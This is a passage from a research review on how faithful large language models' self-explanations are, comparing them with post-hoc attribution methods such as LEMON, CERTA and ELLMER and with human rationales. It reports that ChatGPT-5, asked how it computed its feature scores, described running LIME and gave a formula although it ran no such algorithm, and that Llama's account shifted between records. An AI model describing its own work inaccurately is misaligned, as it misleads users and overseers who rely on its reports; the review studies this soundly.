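Self-explanations depended heavily on the prompt. For Claude and Llama, Kendall's tau between the field rankings from two prompts was often between 0 and 0.5, and for ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6. The models' self-reported scores also had little connection with their counterfactuals. For every model and prompt, on average no more than 5% of the words that the model proposed to change were among its highest-scoring words. For whole fields, the average ranged from 1% to 45%.

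Teofili and colleagues compared the self-explanations with three post-hoc methods that alter the records and rerun the model. LEMON adapts LIME, MINUN searches for counterfactuals, and CERTA produces both scores and counterfactuals. The table also includes the researchers' hybrid method, ELLMER. Faithfulness is the area under the F1 curve, as in Atanasova and colleagues' deletion test, so lower is better.

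| Measure | Self-explanations | Post-hoc and hybrid methods |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, fields | 0.15 to 0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Faithfulness, words | 0.13 to 0.31 | below 0.1 |
| Counterfactuals that reverse the answer, fields | 63% to 81% | 82% to 100% |

The tests somewhat favour the post-hoc methods. LEMON and CERTA may benefit because they calculate their scores by altering the input, like LIME in other deletion tests. CERTA's counterfactuals always succeed because it builds them from changes that have already reversed the answer. But these advantages come from checking the model's behaviour, and a self-explanation can be produced without that check.

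Post-hoc scores weren't very consistent either. When the researchers averaged CERTA's word scores within each field and compared those averages with its field scores, the average tau was only 0.15 to 0.35, depending on the model.

Teofili and colleagues also asked each model how it had calculated its scores. None of the models had run an attribution algorithm, but ChatGPT-5 usually described running LIME and gave the formula. In some answers, it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a simple rule that compares the fields one by one, and Llama's description changed from record to record.

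Self-explanations can still reduce the computation a post-hoc method needs. ELLMER collects the features that appear most often in the model's self-explanations under the three prompts and tests only those. It came close to the quality of the full post-hoc methods with up to ten times less computation. Self-explanations therefore seem to include many of the features that matter, even if the scores they give those features are unreliable.

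Larger models may do better at some kinds of self-explanation. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models and found that the larger ones more often proposed edits that reversed their own predictions. Training can also help. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce explanations that depend on the same input features as their answers, without lowering accuracy. As with classifiers trained to make explainers agree, the closer match was a training goal, so it is not independent evidence that the explanations are true.

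### Few direct measurements of agreement

No published comparison seems to measure how well LIME, SHAP, gradient methods and attention agree on answers written by a large model, with the explained output and the scored words held constant. Tan and colleagues compare three explainers by masking, not by the overlap of their top words. Teofili and colleagues don't correlate self-reported scores with post-hoc ones.

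The available comparisons are small or concern other tasks. *DMDIntel* (2026) lists the top tokens from integrated gradients, SHAP and two other methods for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The lists differ, but they cover only a few example sentences, and the paper proposes one of the four methods. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compares three models' self-explanations with SHAP on financial tables, where the models often did little better than guessing. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) finds that methods agree well only with others of the same type, but its 12 methods score training examples instead of input words.

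There is more evidence on agreement with people, although it also comes from classification. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral to classify texts and pick out the words that supported the answer. For short film reviews, Cohen's kappa between the models' choices and people's was mostly 0.4 to 0.6, but just above 0.3 for some models in Danish or Italian. Agreement depended strongly on text length and task difficulty. People also found some of the material difficult. On claims about climate change, the average kappa between two annotators was only 0.36.

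In the same study, LRP and gradient × input tended to emphasise formatting and structural tokens, which people have no reason to mark. This is consistent with Nguyen's experiment, where chat markers received 36% of the score. Tan and colleagues left such tokens out when they normalised their scores. An explainer's agreement with people may therefore depend on whether the researcher removes these tokens before choosing the top words.

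*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) found instead that attribution methods generally matched human rationales better than the words models chose when prompted did, especially after fine-tuning. The two studies used different models, tasks and attribution methods, so they don't show which kind of explanation matches human rationales better in general.

Several findings about classifiers remain untested for generated text. Neely and colleagues found that many pairs of explainers gave almost unrelated rankings on DistilBERT, but nobody seems to have measured whether this also happens when a much larger model writes an answer. It is also unknown whether explainers agree better on phrases than on single words in generated text, or whether the gradient norm finds planted shortcuts as reliably as it does in BERT. Bogaert and colleagues showed that 100 copies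 of one classifier can have quite different explanations, but repeating the experiment with a large generative model would be far too expensive.
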